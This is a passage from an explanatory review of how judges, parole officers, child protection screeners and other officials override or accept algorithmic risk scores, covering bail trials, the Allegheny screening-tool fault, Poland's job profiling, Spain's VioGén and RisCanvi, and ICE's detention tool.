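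Twenty-eight of the judges answered a survey about how they decide whether to require money bail. The better-performing judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and less to race. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no detectable difference to performance, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better-performing group.

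All of these judges had some information that the tool lacked, but most of them used it badly. This supports the economists' point that people can have private information without using it well.

Release conditions may partly explain why some judges did better. The better judges more often released people on condition that they accept supervision or addiction treatment, while the weaker ones relied more on money bail. If supervision and treatment prevent misconduct, some of the better judges may have been no better at predicting risk but made the people they released less risky. A court might still want to copy those judges, but it would be copying their release conditions rather than their overrides.

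### The Dane County trial

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers randomized whether the judge saw a risk score. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and staff gave the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) only if the number was even. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal record to rate the risk of a missed hearing, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which means release on a signed promise to return to court.

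Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Formula recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Formula recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
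| All departures | 30.1% | 24.5% |

When the judge hadn't seen the formula's recommendation, the judge and the formula disagreed in 30.1 percent of cases. These disagreements weren't overrides, because the judge had no advice to overrule. Showing the recommendation reduced disagreement by 5.6 percentage points, which raised agreement from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, so very little of the agreement was due to the advice. Someone who knew only the 75.5 percent figure might have diagnosed automation bias, as the EDPS did with the Durham officers.

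The judge in this trial can err by demanding bail from someone who would have behaved without it, or by releasing someone on a promise who then gets into trouble. Only the second kind of error appears in the records. Randomization still makes it possible to compare how often the first kind occurs in the two groups, because both should contain about the same share of people who would behave without bail. Suppose that share is 750 in every 1,000. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of those people in one group and 610 in the other, the judge has needlessly demanded bail from 150 people in the first group and 140 in the second. The difference is 10 whatever the true share is, so researchers don't need to know it.

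Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. Both kinds of error remained about as common, and the judge did not get better at choosing when to overrule the formula.

In the trial, the formula never decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. When the formula recommended a signature bond and the judge required cash, nobody knows how the person would have behaved if released on a promise alone. Even at the end of the range most favorable to the formula, it would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge did, with no clear sign that it would have prevented more crime.

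Whether that makes the formula worse overall depends on how bad one considers needless bail compared with a new offense. For new crimes, the judge did reliably better if a needless demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond that ends in a new offense. In a 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues put that threshold at 0.35 for violent crime. Below these thresholds, the evidence doesn't show which is better. The formula wasn't reliably better at any ratio they tried, from 0.01 to 100.

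The study also tested Llama 3, a language model from 2024, by giving it the facts behind the PSA and asking it to decide on bail. Llama 3 also recommended needless bail more often than the judge did. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, and Llama 3 had none of the judge's other information about the case.

These interim results cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method, not as the final analysis.

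### Why the two studies disagree

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, but the judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm there. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 62 | "The same human judge" with and without the score |
| Harsher option | Jail | Cash bail |
| Algorithm recommended it in | 16% of cases | 36% of cases |
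| Judges chose it in | 17% of cases | 25% of cases |
| Other information | Mostly a written report | A police affidavit and sometimes details from lawyers |
| Standard for judges | Misconduct compared with the algorithm's at the same release rate | Needless bail plus misconduct by people released on a promise |

The most important difference is probably how severe the tools were. Dane County's formula recommended cash bail in more than a third of cases, and the judge imposed it in a quarter. A formula that recommends bail so much more often will also recommend unnecessary bail more often, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. In the mid-Atlantic city, the algorithm and the judges would have jailed almost the same number of people, and Angelova and colleagues removed any remaining difference by comparing them at equal release rates. Their study therefore measured whether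 judges picked the right people to jail, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues measured that and severity together.

So the Dane County judge may have been right to think the formula too harsh, but no better than the formula at telling risky defendants from safe ones. Comparing the judge with a version of the formula that recommends bail in a quarter of cases would help to settle this, and Ben-Michael and colleagues' method allows that comparison.

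Judges in the two places also had different information. In Dane County, the judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a defense lawyer sometimes described the person's job, family and time in the area. Defenders of review have this kind of independent evidence in mind. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, the prosecutor almost never came, and the judge typically asked the defendant no questions. With more evidence, judges there might have made better decisions, or they might have made more mistakes.

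Dane County's result may also reflect which judges were studied. If one judge in ten beats the algorithm, a study of one judge or very few could easily include one who does.

The judges also had different legal aims. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may consider only the risk of misconduct. Wisconsin law also requires judges to consider other factors, such as a person's ties to the community, so some departures that count as errors in the trial may have been sound applications of the law. This difference can't explain why the judge did better than the formula, because counting those departures as errors makes the judge look worse.

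The two studies are therefore compatible. Judges can improve on a tool that is too severe by being more lenient with everyone, which requires no special insight into individuals. Identifying the defendants whom a reasonable tool has scored wrongly is much harder, and most of the 62 judges couldn't do it.

### Sentencing and the *Loomis* ruling

Overrides are even harder to judge at sentencing, where preventing crime is only one of the aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied Virginia, which gives judges risk scores for some people convicted of felonies. They looked at how sentences and reoffending changed when the state introduced the scores, and at what happened on either side of a score cutoff. This avoided the selective labels problem because they didn't have to determine whether each override was right.

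Virginia's judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But Stevenson and Doleac found no clear reduction in reoffending or in the use of prison. One reason is that judges often departed from the tool to be more lenient with young defendants. The tool rates young people as high-risk because they reoffend more, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing.

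Scoring those sentences as predictions ignores what the judges thought the defendants deserved, a mistake that Ludwig and Mullainathan call omitted payoff bias. Catch rates therefore can't measure how well review works in sentencing unless people agree on what a correct sentence is.

Whether judges are right when they overrule a risk score matters for *State v. Loomis*, because Wisconsin's Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it let them consult the COMPAS score. The court also barred judges from using a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it required the reports that judges receive to include written warnings about the tool's limits.

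The bail studies give some reason to doubt that these safeguards are enough. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city were trained in how the scores worked and were completely free to reject them, yet they chose the wrong scores to reject. The Virginia results are more encouraging, because judges there still treated the defendant's age as a reason for leniency when they had the score. But neither study tests the court's assumption directly, because neither measures whether judges who have read the warnings give less weight to a COMPAS score that is wrong than to one that is right.

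### Following a recommendation for cover

Judges may also follow a tool for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. In Kentucky, bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this difference to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

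This fits Albright's suggestion that a lenient recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. Without a recommendation, a worried judge can avoid blame by being strict, because of the selective labels problem: neither researchers nor the public can see whether a detained defendant would have come to court.

The results fit that explanation but don't prove it, since judges might also take a recommendation as a sign of what the state expects of them. On either account, the software didn't necessarily mislead Kentucky's judges. Some may have already wanted to release more people but felt able to only once a tool recommended it.

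### Parole officers in Georgia

The selective labels problem is milder in parole supervision, because everyone has already left prison and can reoffend. But researchers can't see how a person would have done under a different level of supervision.

In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A tool scores each person from 1 to 10 and uses the score to recommend standard, high or specialized supervision, but the parole officer can choose another level. Officers overrode the tool for 26 percent of the 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cutoff between two levels, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 and lighter supervision for 941.

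People supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were rearrested less often over three years than people for whom officers followed it. The gap was 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on which other differences the analysis took into account. Lighter supervision than recommended made no significant difference to rearrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that officers' discretion is useful in both directions, since lenient overrides save staff time with no apparent increase in rearrests.

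This is the most favorable result for human overrides in the court and parole research described here, but it is also one of the weaker ones. Stricter supervision might reduce rearrests for almost anyone, in which case officers would get good results even if they picked people at random. The officers also chose whom to supervise more strictly, so the groups may have differed from the start. Assamidanov and Powell argue that officers picked riskier people, which would mean the true benefit is even larger. Their figures are mixed. People with harsh overrides had more convictions for violence, but they were also about a year older and had fewer previous felony arrests than those for whom officers followed the tool, and both of these usually go with fewer rearrests.

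The result for lenient overrides is harder to explain away. Rearrests didn't rise when officers relaxed supervision, though they should have if strict supervision works for everyone. Officers may have recognized people who didn't need close supervision.

*Algorithmic Risk and Discretion*, a more recent paper for an August 2026 conference, examines how risk scores and other information relate to harsher or more lenient sanctions when someone breaks a parole condition, for example by missing a curfew. It uses 15 years of records from a state parole agency, with a preliminary sample of 25,611 sets of violations and sanctions. This could help explain why officers depart from a guideline, but not whether they were right to do so.

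### Do judges rubber-stamp the scores?

Judges or officers followed the tool in most cases, departing from it in 18 percent of cases in the mid-Atlantic city, 24.5 percent in Dane County and 26 percent of borderline cases in Georgia. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe high rates of override and conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

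The recommendations still influence judges somewhat. In the mid-Atlantic city, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the tool's advice switched from release to jail. The drop would have been 100 points if judges had followed every recommendation, and there would have been no sudden drop if they had ignored the tool.

Judges can override a tool often without examining each case with care, as the five-minute hearings suggest. Frequent overrides can also do a lot of harm. In the mid-Atlantic city, an estimated 13.8 percent of the people whom the tool recommended for release would have missed court or been arrested again if all of them had gone free. A judge who jailed some of them at random would therefore lock up about 86 people who would have done neither for every 14 who would have. By the condition set out earlier, such overrides make sense only to someone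 willing to jail about six people who would have caused no such problem to stop one who would.

Green's claim that officials merely approve what the machine recommends therefore doesn't fit these courts well, but the mid-Atlantic city closely fits his other claim, that people are bad at judging when to depart from a machine's advice.

### Race and overrides

In the mid-Atlantic city, the people whom judges jailed against the tool's advice were more often non-white than those they released in line with it. That alone doesn't show bias, since those jailed also had longer criminal records. The judges' reaction to unrelated violent crimes is stronger evidence. After hearing such a case, they released non-white defendants 10 percentage points less often, even though the later defendants were similar to the earlier ones. The change for white defendants was under one point and not statistically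 significant.

Angelova and colleagues also compared white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges treated the two groups more equally than the algorithm would have, though they did not close the racial gap completely. In this city, these tended to be the judges who predicted misconduct well.

In Dane County, by contrast, seeing the PSA had little effect on racial differences in the judge's decisions, according to Imai and colleagues. But following the formula alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did, and the evidence for this was especially strong for non-white arrestees. By overruling the formula to be more lenient, the judge probably spared many of them from having to raise bail money.

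In Georgia, 65 percent of the people whom officers supervised more strictly than the tool recommended were Black, compared with 57 percent when officers followed the recommendation. Those figures aren't adjusted for differences in criminal history. Rearrest rates can't fully show whether the officers were fair either, because arrests depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If police watch Black neighborhoods more closely, a biased decision to supervise a Black parolee more strictly may look correct when that person is arrested again.

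## Did child protection staff notice wrong scores?

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child protection staff wrong risk scores. Researchers later recalculated the correct scores, so they could see which ones had been wrong, whereas researchers who study bail have to estimate which scores judges should have rejected. County staff often made sound decisions even when the score was badly wrong, but it is much less clear that they knew it was wrong or helped to find the fault.

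### From a phone call to an investigation

The county's hotline received 15,768 reports about children in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). A call screener typically spends 30 to 60 minutes on a report, listening to the caller, looking up the family in county records and recommending whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the decision. State law requires an investigation in some cases, such as reports of sexual abuse, whatever the score.

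The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, launched in August 2016, originally gave each child two scores from 1 to 20. One was for the risk of removal from home within two years if the county investigated, and the other was for the risk of a new report within two years if it didn't. Staff saw only the highest score among all the children in a report. If a child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory" flag, but a supervisor could still decide against an investigation.

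### The fault

When a screener ran the tool, some database queries returned zero even though the family's records contained data, so the model could treat a family with several earlier reports as having none. The county's account suggests this likely happened because programmers had linked some of the model's inputs to tables that were filled in only later, while the data at the time of the call was still in temporary tables.

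In a 2022 reanalysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff saw with recalculated scores for 10,946 reports between August 2016 and December 2017. The displayed score was too low in 53 percent of cases and too high in 24 percent. Most differences were small, and about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. Some differences came from facts that emerged later, such as which adult was the suspected abuser, rather than from software errors.

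The flag was affected more seriously:

| | Flag should have appeared | Flag should not have appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Staff saw the flag | 891 | 41 |
| Staff did not see the flag | 1,958 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the cases that should have had a flag didn't get one.

### What staff did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff investigated 66 percent of all flagged cases but 57 percent of those flagged by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those where the score understated the risk and about 30 percent of the others. If staff had followed only the displayed score, these two rates would have been about the same.

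The finding about mistaken flags is weak because the later count found only 41 such cases, and a gap of nine percentage points among so few could easily be due to chance. Staff also seem to have investigated wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations less often led to further action. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this as a hint of automation bias, though the result fell short of the strict significance threshold they had set.

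The finding about understated risk is based on thousands of cases. Staff investigated about the same share of the cases that should have been flagged whether or not the flag appeared. This was true even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

These extra investigations also seem to have been worthwhile. After visiting a family, a social worker decides whether to open a child welfare case. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened cases for more than half of those whose risk the score had understated and for 15 percent of the rest. These social workers couldn't see the score, so they weren't just following it. But they may have relied on much of the same family history as the hotline staff, and nobody knows what they would have found in the families that hotline staff chose not to investigate.

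### Understated and overstated risk

Staff were much better at correcting scores that understated risk than scores that overstated it. The highest range of scores was the only one in which staff were less likely to investigate when the displayed score was too high.

The kind of error may explain some of this. If the software lost a family's history, a screener could see a low score next to a long case file. The software could overstate a score when it lost information that would have lowered it. Receiving public benefits, for example, lowered the score for 45 percent of families. Missing information of this kind is probably harder to notice than a missing history of neglect. Staff may also prefer making an unnecessary visit to leaving a child in danger.

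De-Arteaga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Maryland judges also caught errors in one direction better than in the other. The judges received sentencing recommendations that contained human errors. They tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high but, for violent offenses, to follow ones that were mistakenly too low.

A bigger problem for the Allegheny study is that the fault did not affect families at random, because those with long histories had more data to lose. Among cases with the same recalculated score, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score had been too low as when it had been right. Among investigated cases, the odds that a family was accepted for services or had a case reopened were about 2.8 times as high. These families were apparently in more trouble than even the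 correct score indicated, so staff may have responded to that trouble without noticing an error in the score.

### A correct score can still be misleading

The study counts a score as wrong if it differs from what the model should have displayed, not if it is wrong about the child. Staff can have good reasons to dismiss a correct flag, so treating the corrected flag as the right answer in every case isn't a fair test of their decisions. They would look like bad reviewers by that test, because applying the 2020 rates to the 2022 counts suggests they dismissed about 18 mistaken flags and about 300 correct ones. To meet the condition set out earlier, their catch rate would have had to be about 22 times their false rejection rate, but it was only about 1.3 times.

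In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) explain that removal from home is an imperfect measure of risk because some children in danger need help that doesn't involve separating them from their parents. In the hotline data, they found cases that staff consistently treated as high-risk but a model trained to predict removal did not. They warn that agreement among staff doesn't prove the staff right, because it may come from a shared prejudice.

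The fault study therefore tests whether staff can cope with bad inputs, but not whether they can cope with a badly designed model. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of the tool, criticizes its design and points out that the tool's creators called one threshold for selecting variables "rather arbitrary". The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2023) reported that the tool had at times used data related to disability benefits and mental health diagnoses, and that the county said hotline workers could always override it.

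The fault study gives that defense little support. Staff could make up for a history missing from the score because it was in the file. If a model gives too much weight to a parent's depression, a screener who checks the file will find the diagnosis there and see nothing wrong.

### Correcting a case is not the same as finding the fault

A screener who never looked at the score could have done well on much of this test by investigating families whose records or callers sounded alarming. Before the tool arrived, staff investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have deserved a flag, which shows that they would have picked out most of these families without a score. Afterward they investigated 71 percent, so they didn't ignore the tool completely.

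According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the county discovered the fault some time after the launch. They praise the county for disclosing it but don't say who found it, and neither does the county in its 2019 account. The county says the experience of screeners and supervisors highlighted some issues with the tool, but not whether this fault was one of them.

In a survey by outside evaluators in the tool's first year, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. They told a supervisor, checked the available data or contacted technology staff. Some of these scores may have been calculated correctly, because screeners also complained that the tool couldn't account for improvements in a family's situation.

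A screener could correct a case by judging one family, but to find the fault, somebody had to notice that many odd scores had the same cause. That was hard for screeners because they saw the scores but not the inputs, and could assume that a strangely low score was based on correct data. An analyst with thousands of cases could have counted how often an input was zero and compared that with the records. The county admits that its original quality checks weren't good enough. It has since given staff a way to report surprising scores, and in 2019 it was developing automatic alerts for unusual changes in the data.

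Good reviewers can make a fault in the software harder to find. If they investigate the right families despite low scores but don't report the errors, fewer cases go wrong and managers have less reason to examine the software. The county therefore also needs staff to report the scores they reject.

In late 2017, frontline managers did not tell the department about a problem with how screeners were using the tool. The hotline was short of staff and overwhelmed with calls, so screeners began sorting reports by how serious they sounded before running the tool. Some of the reports they had set aside as not serious turned out a week or two later to have high scores. The department writes that "we were lucky to catch the issue at all". The fault was in the procedure, not the software, but a manager who works around a procedural problem without reporting it might do the same with a software fault.

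Hotline screeners could handle every call perfectly for years without discovering some errors, such as a mistake in how the tool was tested. The tool's developers first reported that, when comparing a child who was later removed from home with one who wasn't, it gave the higher score to the removed child about 77 or 78 percent of the time. According to Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, that figure was too high because some siblings were split between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. The county now reports 70 percent.

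### What may have helped the staff

De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly credit the staff's access to the call and the original records, their time to review them, and their experience from before the tool was introduced. These explanations are plausible, but the study had no comparison group without these advantages, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

It is also unclear whether more information about the score would have helped staff. If the tool had displayed its inputs, screeners might have spotted the false zeros, but they might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the records. In the evaluators' survey, more than 60 percent said they rarely or never did an extra search when the score was high. Some had already searched, while others thought it unnecessary because the score used the same data. Screeners who skip the records because they think the score already covers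 them lose the main protection against this kind of fault.

The county took a less favorable view of its staff's overrides than De-Arteaga and colleagues did. It published these figures for December 2016 to November 2018:

| Score category | Share of reports investigated | Share of investigated reports accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 61% | 45% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
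| Low | 31% | 35% |

The county worried that staff were dismissing too many of the highest scores. Many of these scores were for older children with long histories whose latest report didn't sound like abuse or neglect. Hospital data suggested that high scores reflected real danger. Of the children with the highest removal score, 0.65 percent had hospital visits for self-inflicted injury or suicide, compared with 0.03 percent of those with the lowest. Under the second version of the tool, introduced in November 2018, high-risk cases are investigated by default, and supervisors must justify in writing a decision not to investigate. The county reported in 2019 that defaults like this had done little to increase staff's agreement with the model.

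But the table's figures for low-scoring families support the staff's judgment. When staff chose to investigate a low-scoring family, social workers accepted it for services 35 percent of the time, not far below the rate for mandatory cases. Staff were apparently good at picking the low-scoring families who needed help, although a score that measured need poorly would produce a similar pattern. Staff may have been right to distrust low scores but too quick to dismiss high scores for teenagers.

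### Race and overrides

*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the staff's decisions with a rule of investigating every child with a high score. Under that rule, the county would have investigated 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff using the tool investigated 50.2 percent of Black children and 43.1 percent of white children, a gap of 7.1 points.

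The comparison is somewhat unfair because the rule would also have meant many more investigations overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming the same number of investigations under the tool as under the staff. Staff investigated 62 percent of reports involving a Black child and 53 percent of the rest. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 66 and 51 percent, so the gap was still smaller when people decided.

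This doesn't mean that staff used their overrides to correct racial bias. The gap in Stapleton and colleagues' data was already only 7.8 points before the tool arrived, so staff may have kept deciding much as they had before. De-Arteaga and colleagues also found no sign that staff treated the score differently depending on a child's race, and attribute the smaller gap to the other information staff used.

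A smaller gap doesn't show that the decisions were more accurate either. In their first analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found that the tool alone would have been right 4.5 percentage points more often than the staff. The county then told them that an identifier in their data sometimes mixed up one child with another, and sent a corrected dataset. With the new data, the staff were right 2 points more often than the tool. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. They also question whether staff should be judged by the outcomes the tool predicts, since staff may not be trying to predict them.

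### Two randomized trials

Two trials have since tested whether staff make better decisions when they see a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether child protection workers had an algorithm's support when deciding which families to investigate. They report that access to the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent in a sample of 4,681. Admissions are a better measure of harm than removals from home because the agency doesn't decide who goes to hospital. But serious injuries are uncommon, so a large percentage change may involve few children.

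Grimon and Mills also found that workers scrutinized other information in the case more effectively when the algorithm drew attention to it. A score may therefore help people use independent evidence, although critics of automation fear it will replace that evidence.

According to *Better Together?*, the tool also reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children, perhaps because workers could rely on a low score instead of a stereotype. Workers in this agency already wanted to treat families more equally, so the tool might not have this effect elsewhere.

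The other trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026), covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score along with the usual records provided more services to the highest-risk children and placed more of them in foster care, but changed little for lower-risk children. There were fewer later reports of maltreatment, and no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports don't prove that every extra placement was right, because moving a child out of a home may itself reduce reports about that home.

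Both trials compare people who have a score with people who don't. They are good evidence that a tool can improve decisions when people keep their discretion, but they don't show whether the improvement came from following good scores or rejecting bad ones. Researchers could directly measure how often staff catch wrong scores by deliberately giving them wrong scores, but De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this unethical when real children are involved. Researchers therefore have to rely on accidental faults like Allegheny County's.

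## Agencies where staff accept almost every score

Judges and child protection staff often depart from risk scores, but officials in some other agencies have the same formal power and almost never use it. As with Durham's officers and HART, frequent agreement doesn't by itself prove that staff approve scores without checking them. Most of these agencies never found out how often their tools were wrong.

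### Job centers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the kinds of help each person could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, a clerk interviewed each person at a computer, the software gave each piece of information between 0 and 8 points, and the total decided the profile. The clerk had to choose from fixed answers, such as 22 possible obstacles to finding a job, even though the questions sounded open-ended. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2 percent of people were placed in the first profile, 65 percent in the second and 33 percent in the third.

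Clerks could change the system's results, but they questioned fewer than one in 100 of its decisions, according to a 2020 article on AI in government by Kuziemski and Misuraca. The two researchers blame a lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors, and a belief that the process was objective.

All three reasons point to rubber-stamping, but nobody knows how many profiles were wrong. If the software wrongly decided that training wouldn't help someone, that person didn't get the training, so the mistake never showed. The same problem hides judges' errors when they jail people before trial. The statistics behind the tool were also hard to check. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out that because access to such algorithms is restricted, it is often unknown whether the models were applied correctly or the data were reliable.

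The override rate may also understate how much the clerks intervened. A clerk who expected the software to assign someone the wrong profile could choose a different answer from the list of 22. The software would then produce the profile the clerk wanted, and the log would record it as accepted. This could happen wherever the reviewer also fills in the form.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling system in 2018 because a statute should have set the rules on what data job centers collected. The government dropped the system the next year, and no one settled whether clerks had been right to accept the profiles.

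### Domestic violence and prisons in Spain

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén, launched in 2007, to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. The score helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can change the automatic score, but they keep it 95 percent of the time, according to *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms. That figure comes from earlier research by Zurita, so it may not describe how officers work today. Eticas did its audit from outside after the interior ministry did not accept its offer of a free internal one.

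Spanish law requires controls, including audits, for automated decisions by public bodies, but only if no human takes part. In its longer report, *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), Eticas contrasts this rule with VioGén, where officers keep the system's score 95 percent of the time. The audit rule doesn't cover VioGén because officers can change the score, whether or not they do.

Some of VioGén's errors come to light when a woman it has assessed is killed. Lobna Hemid's husband murdered her after the tool had rated her at low risk, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 747*. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a judicial review had examined 98 killings of women whom VioGén had assessed. In 55 of them, the tool had rated the risk as low or negligible.

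A score can rank women usefully by risk even when most of the killings happen in the low-risk group, because that group is so large. The killings therefore don't show that the score is worthless and that officers should have realised this. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that nine in ten of the women assessed had a low or negligible score. The remaining tenth would then account for 43 of the 98 killings, and a woman with a higher score would have been about seven times as likely to be killed as one with a lower score. The true difference in risk could be larger still, since police protect women with high scores more closely and may have prevented some killings.

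We also can't tell from the killings what the officers knew. If a woman told an officer about a threat that the form didn't cover, the officer had independent evidence and should have raised the score. If nothing she said set her apart from thousands of others with low scores, even a careful officer would have accepted it. One would have to read the 55 files to count the cases of each kind. Some officers probably failed to raise a score when they had such evidence, since AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* says that few police staff are trained in gender-based violence and that some of the untrained staff rely blindly on the software.

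Catalonia's prisons use another tool, RisCanvi, to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. About 750 prison staff work with it each day, and although they can disagree with its result, they agree in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

There is better evidence that RisCanvi deserves some trust. Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied it, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. In an experiment, people predicted reoffending more accurately with help from a machine learning version of RisCanvi (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024, *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*). The leniency Castillo describes also suggests that the tool changes some decisions, because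 staff who would be harsher on their own could hardly agree with it so often without adjusting their views or their answers on the form.

The tool still makes plenty of mistakes that staff might catch. Eticas cites a study by the Catalan authorities of prisoners who got temporary release in 2010, in which 42.7 percent of those whom RisCanvi had rated at medium or high risk of a violent offense did not reoffend while out. The sample was small, with 410 fully evaluated prisoners, and they had already been judged safe enough to let out, so the figure may not hold for other prisoners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) examines how models of similar accuracy can disagree about the same person, which means a prisoner's score may depend on which model the developers happened to pick. The paper also cites recent work finding that assessments are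 most accurate when they follow a fixed structure but let trained professionals overrule the prediction.

### How the US immigration agency reduced its overrides

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) introduced its Risk Classification Assessment in 2012. The tool scores each arrested migrant's danger to the public and risk of flight, and can recommend detention or leave the choice to a supervisor. At first it could also recommend release, or bond, which lets a person out in return for a deposit. An officer enters the data and a supervisor makes the final decision. Either one must explain in writing any disagreement with the recommendation.

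ICE officers at first overrode the tool in 21.9 percent of cases, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015). That figure covers 228,095 cases up to the end of 2013, including 41,971 in which the tool made no recommendation. Officers overrode about 27 percent of the recommendations it did make. ICE then changed the scoring, and the override rate fell to 7.6 percent for January to August 2014.

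A drop like that could mean that the tool had become more accurate, but ICE couldn't tell. DHS OIG found that ICE didn't track how many people absconded after it released them, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people it had refused to release. ICE replied that it hadn't built the tool to predict judges' rulings. ICE measured the tool's success partly by the override rate, and DHS OIG objected that this shows only whether the recommendations "match the decisions officers would already make".

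Koulish and Evans (2021), in *Punishing with Impunity*, argue that this gave the designers a reason to please the supervisors. They obtained the scoring rules through freedom of information requests and tracked them through several versions. The version introduced in February 2015 added 14 points for flight risk if someone had entered the country without authorization after January 2014, and 9 points counted as high. Living with close family, a settled address, military service, a citizen spouse or child, and property each took off one point, so someone with all five would still have had 9. The same version stopped recommending bond for anyone. These changes also followed the Obama administration's priorities, so the officers' preferences weren't the only cause.

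The override rate depends heavily on what a tool recommends, because reviewers may reject one kind of recommendation far more often than another. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that ICE officers rejected well over half of the recommendations to release someone and almost none of the recommendations to detain. Suppose they always reject 55 percent of release recommendations and 1 percent of detention recommendations. If 40 percent of recommendations are for release, the override rate is about 23 percent. If the agency edits the tool so that only 5 percent are for release, the override rate falls below 4 percent. The officers would appear much more satisfied with the tool, though neither its accuracy nor their judgment had improved.

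The rate also changed under a single version of the algorithm. In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) analyzed 1.4 million cases and found that officers' disagreement roughly tripled in the run-up to the 2016 election, from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent. The officers' union had endorsed Donald Trump, and Koulish and Calvo interpreted the rise as partly political. Whatever the cause, the override rate can change because of the reviewers' mood as much as the quality of the scores.

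On 5 June 2017 ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, which made it possible to test whether officers judged each case for themselves. People arrested just before and just after that date should have been much alike, so officers deciding on the facts would have released about the same share of them. Hausman shows that releases instead fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. Officers followed recommendations to detain at only a slightly lower rate than before, even though the tool now made them in more than nine of ten cases. When an officer did order a release, supervisors were more likely than before to overrule it.

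This is the best evidence from any of these agencies that reviewers followed the software's output rather than the facts of the case, but it doesn't show that the software misled them. Unlike judges, ICE officers answer to superiors, and they may have understood the new version as an instruction to detain more people. Hausman suggests that this lack of independence may explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Either way, human review gave migrants little protection from the change.

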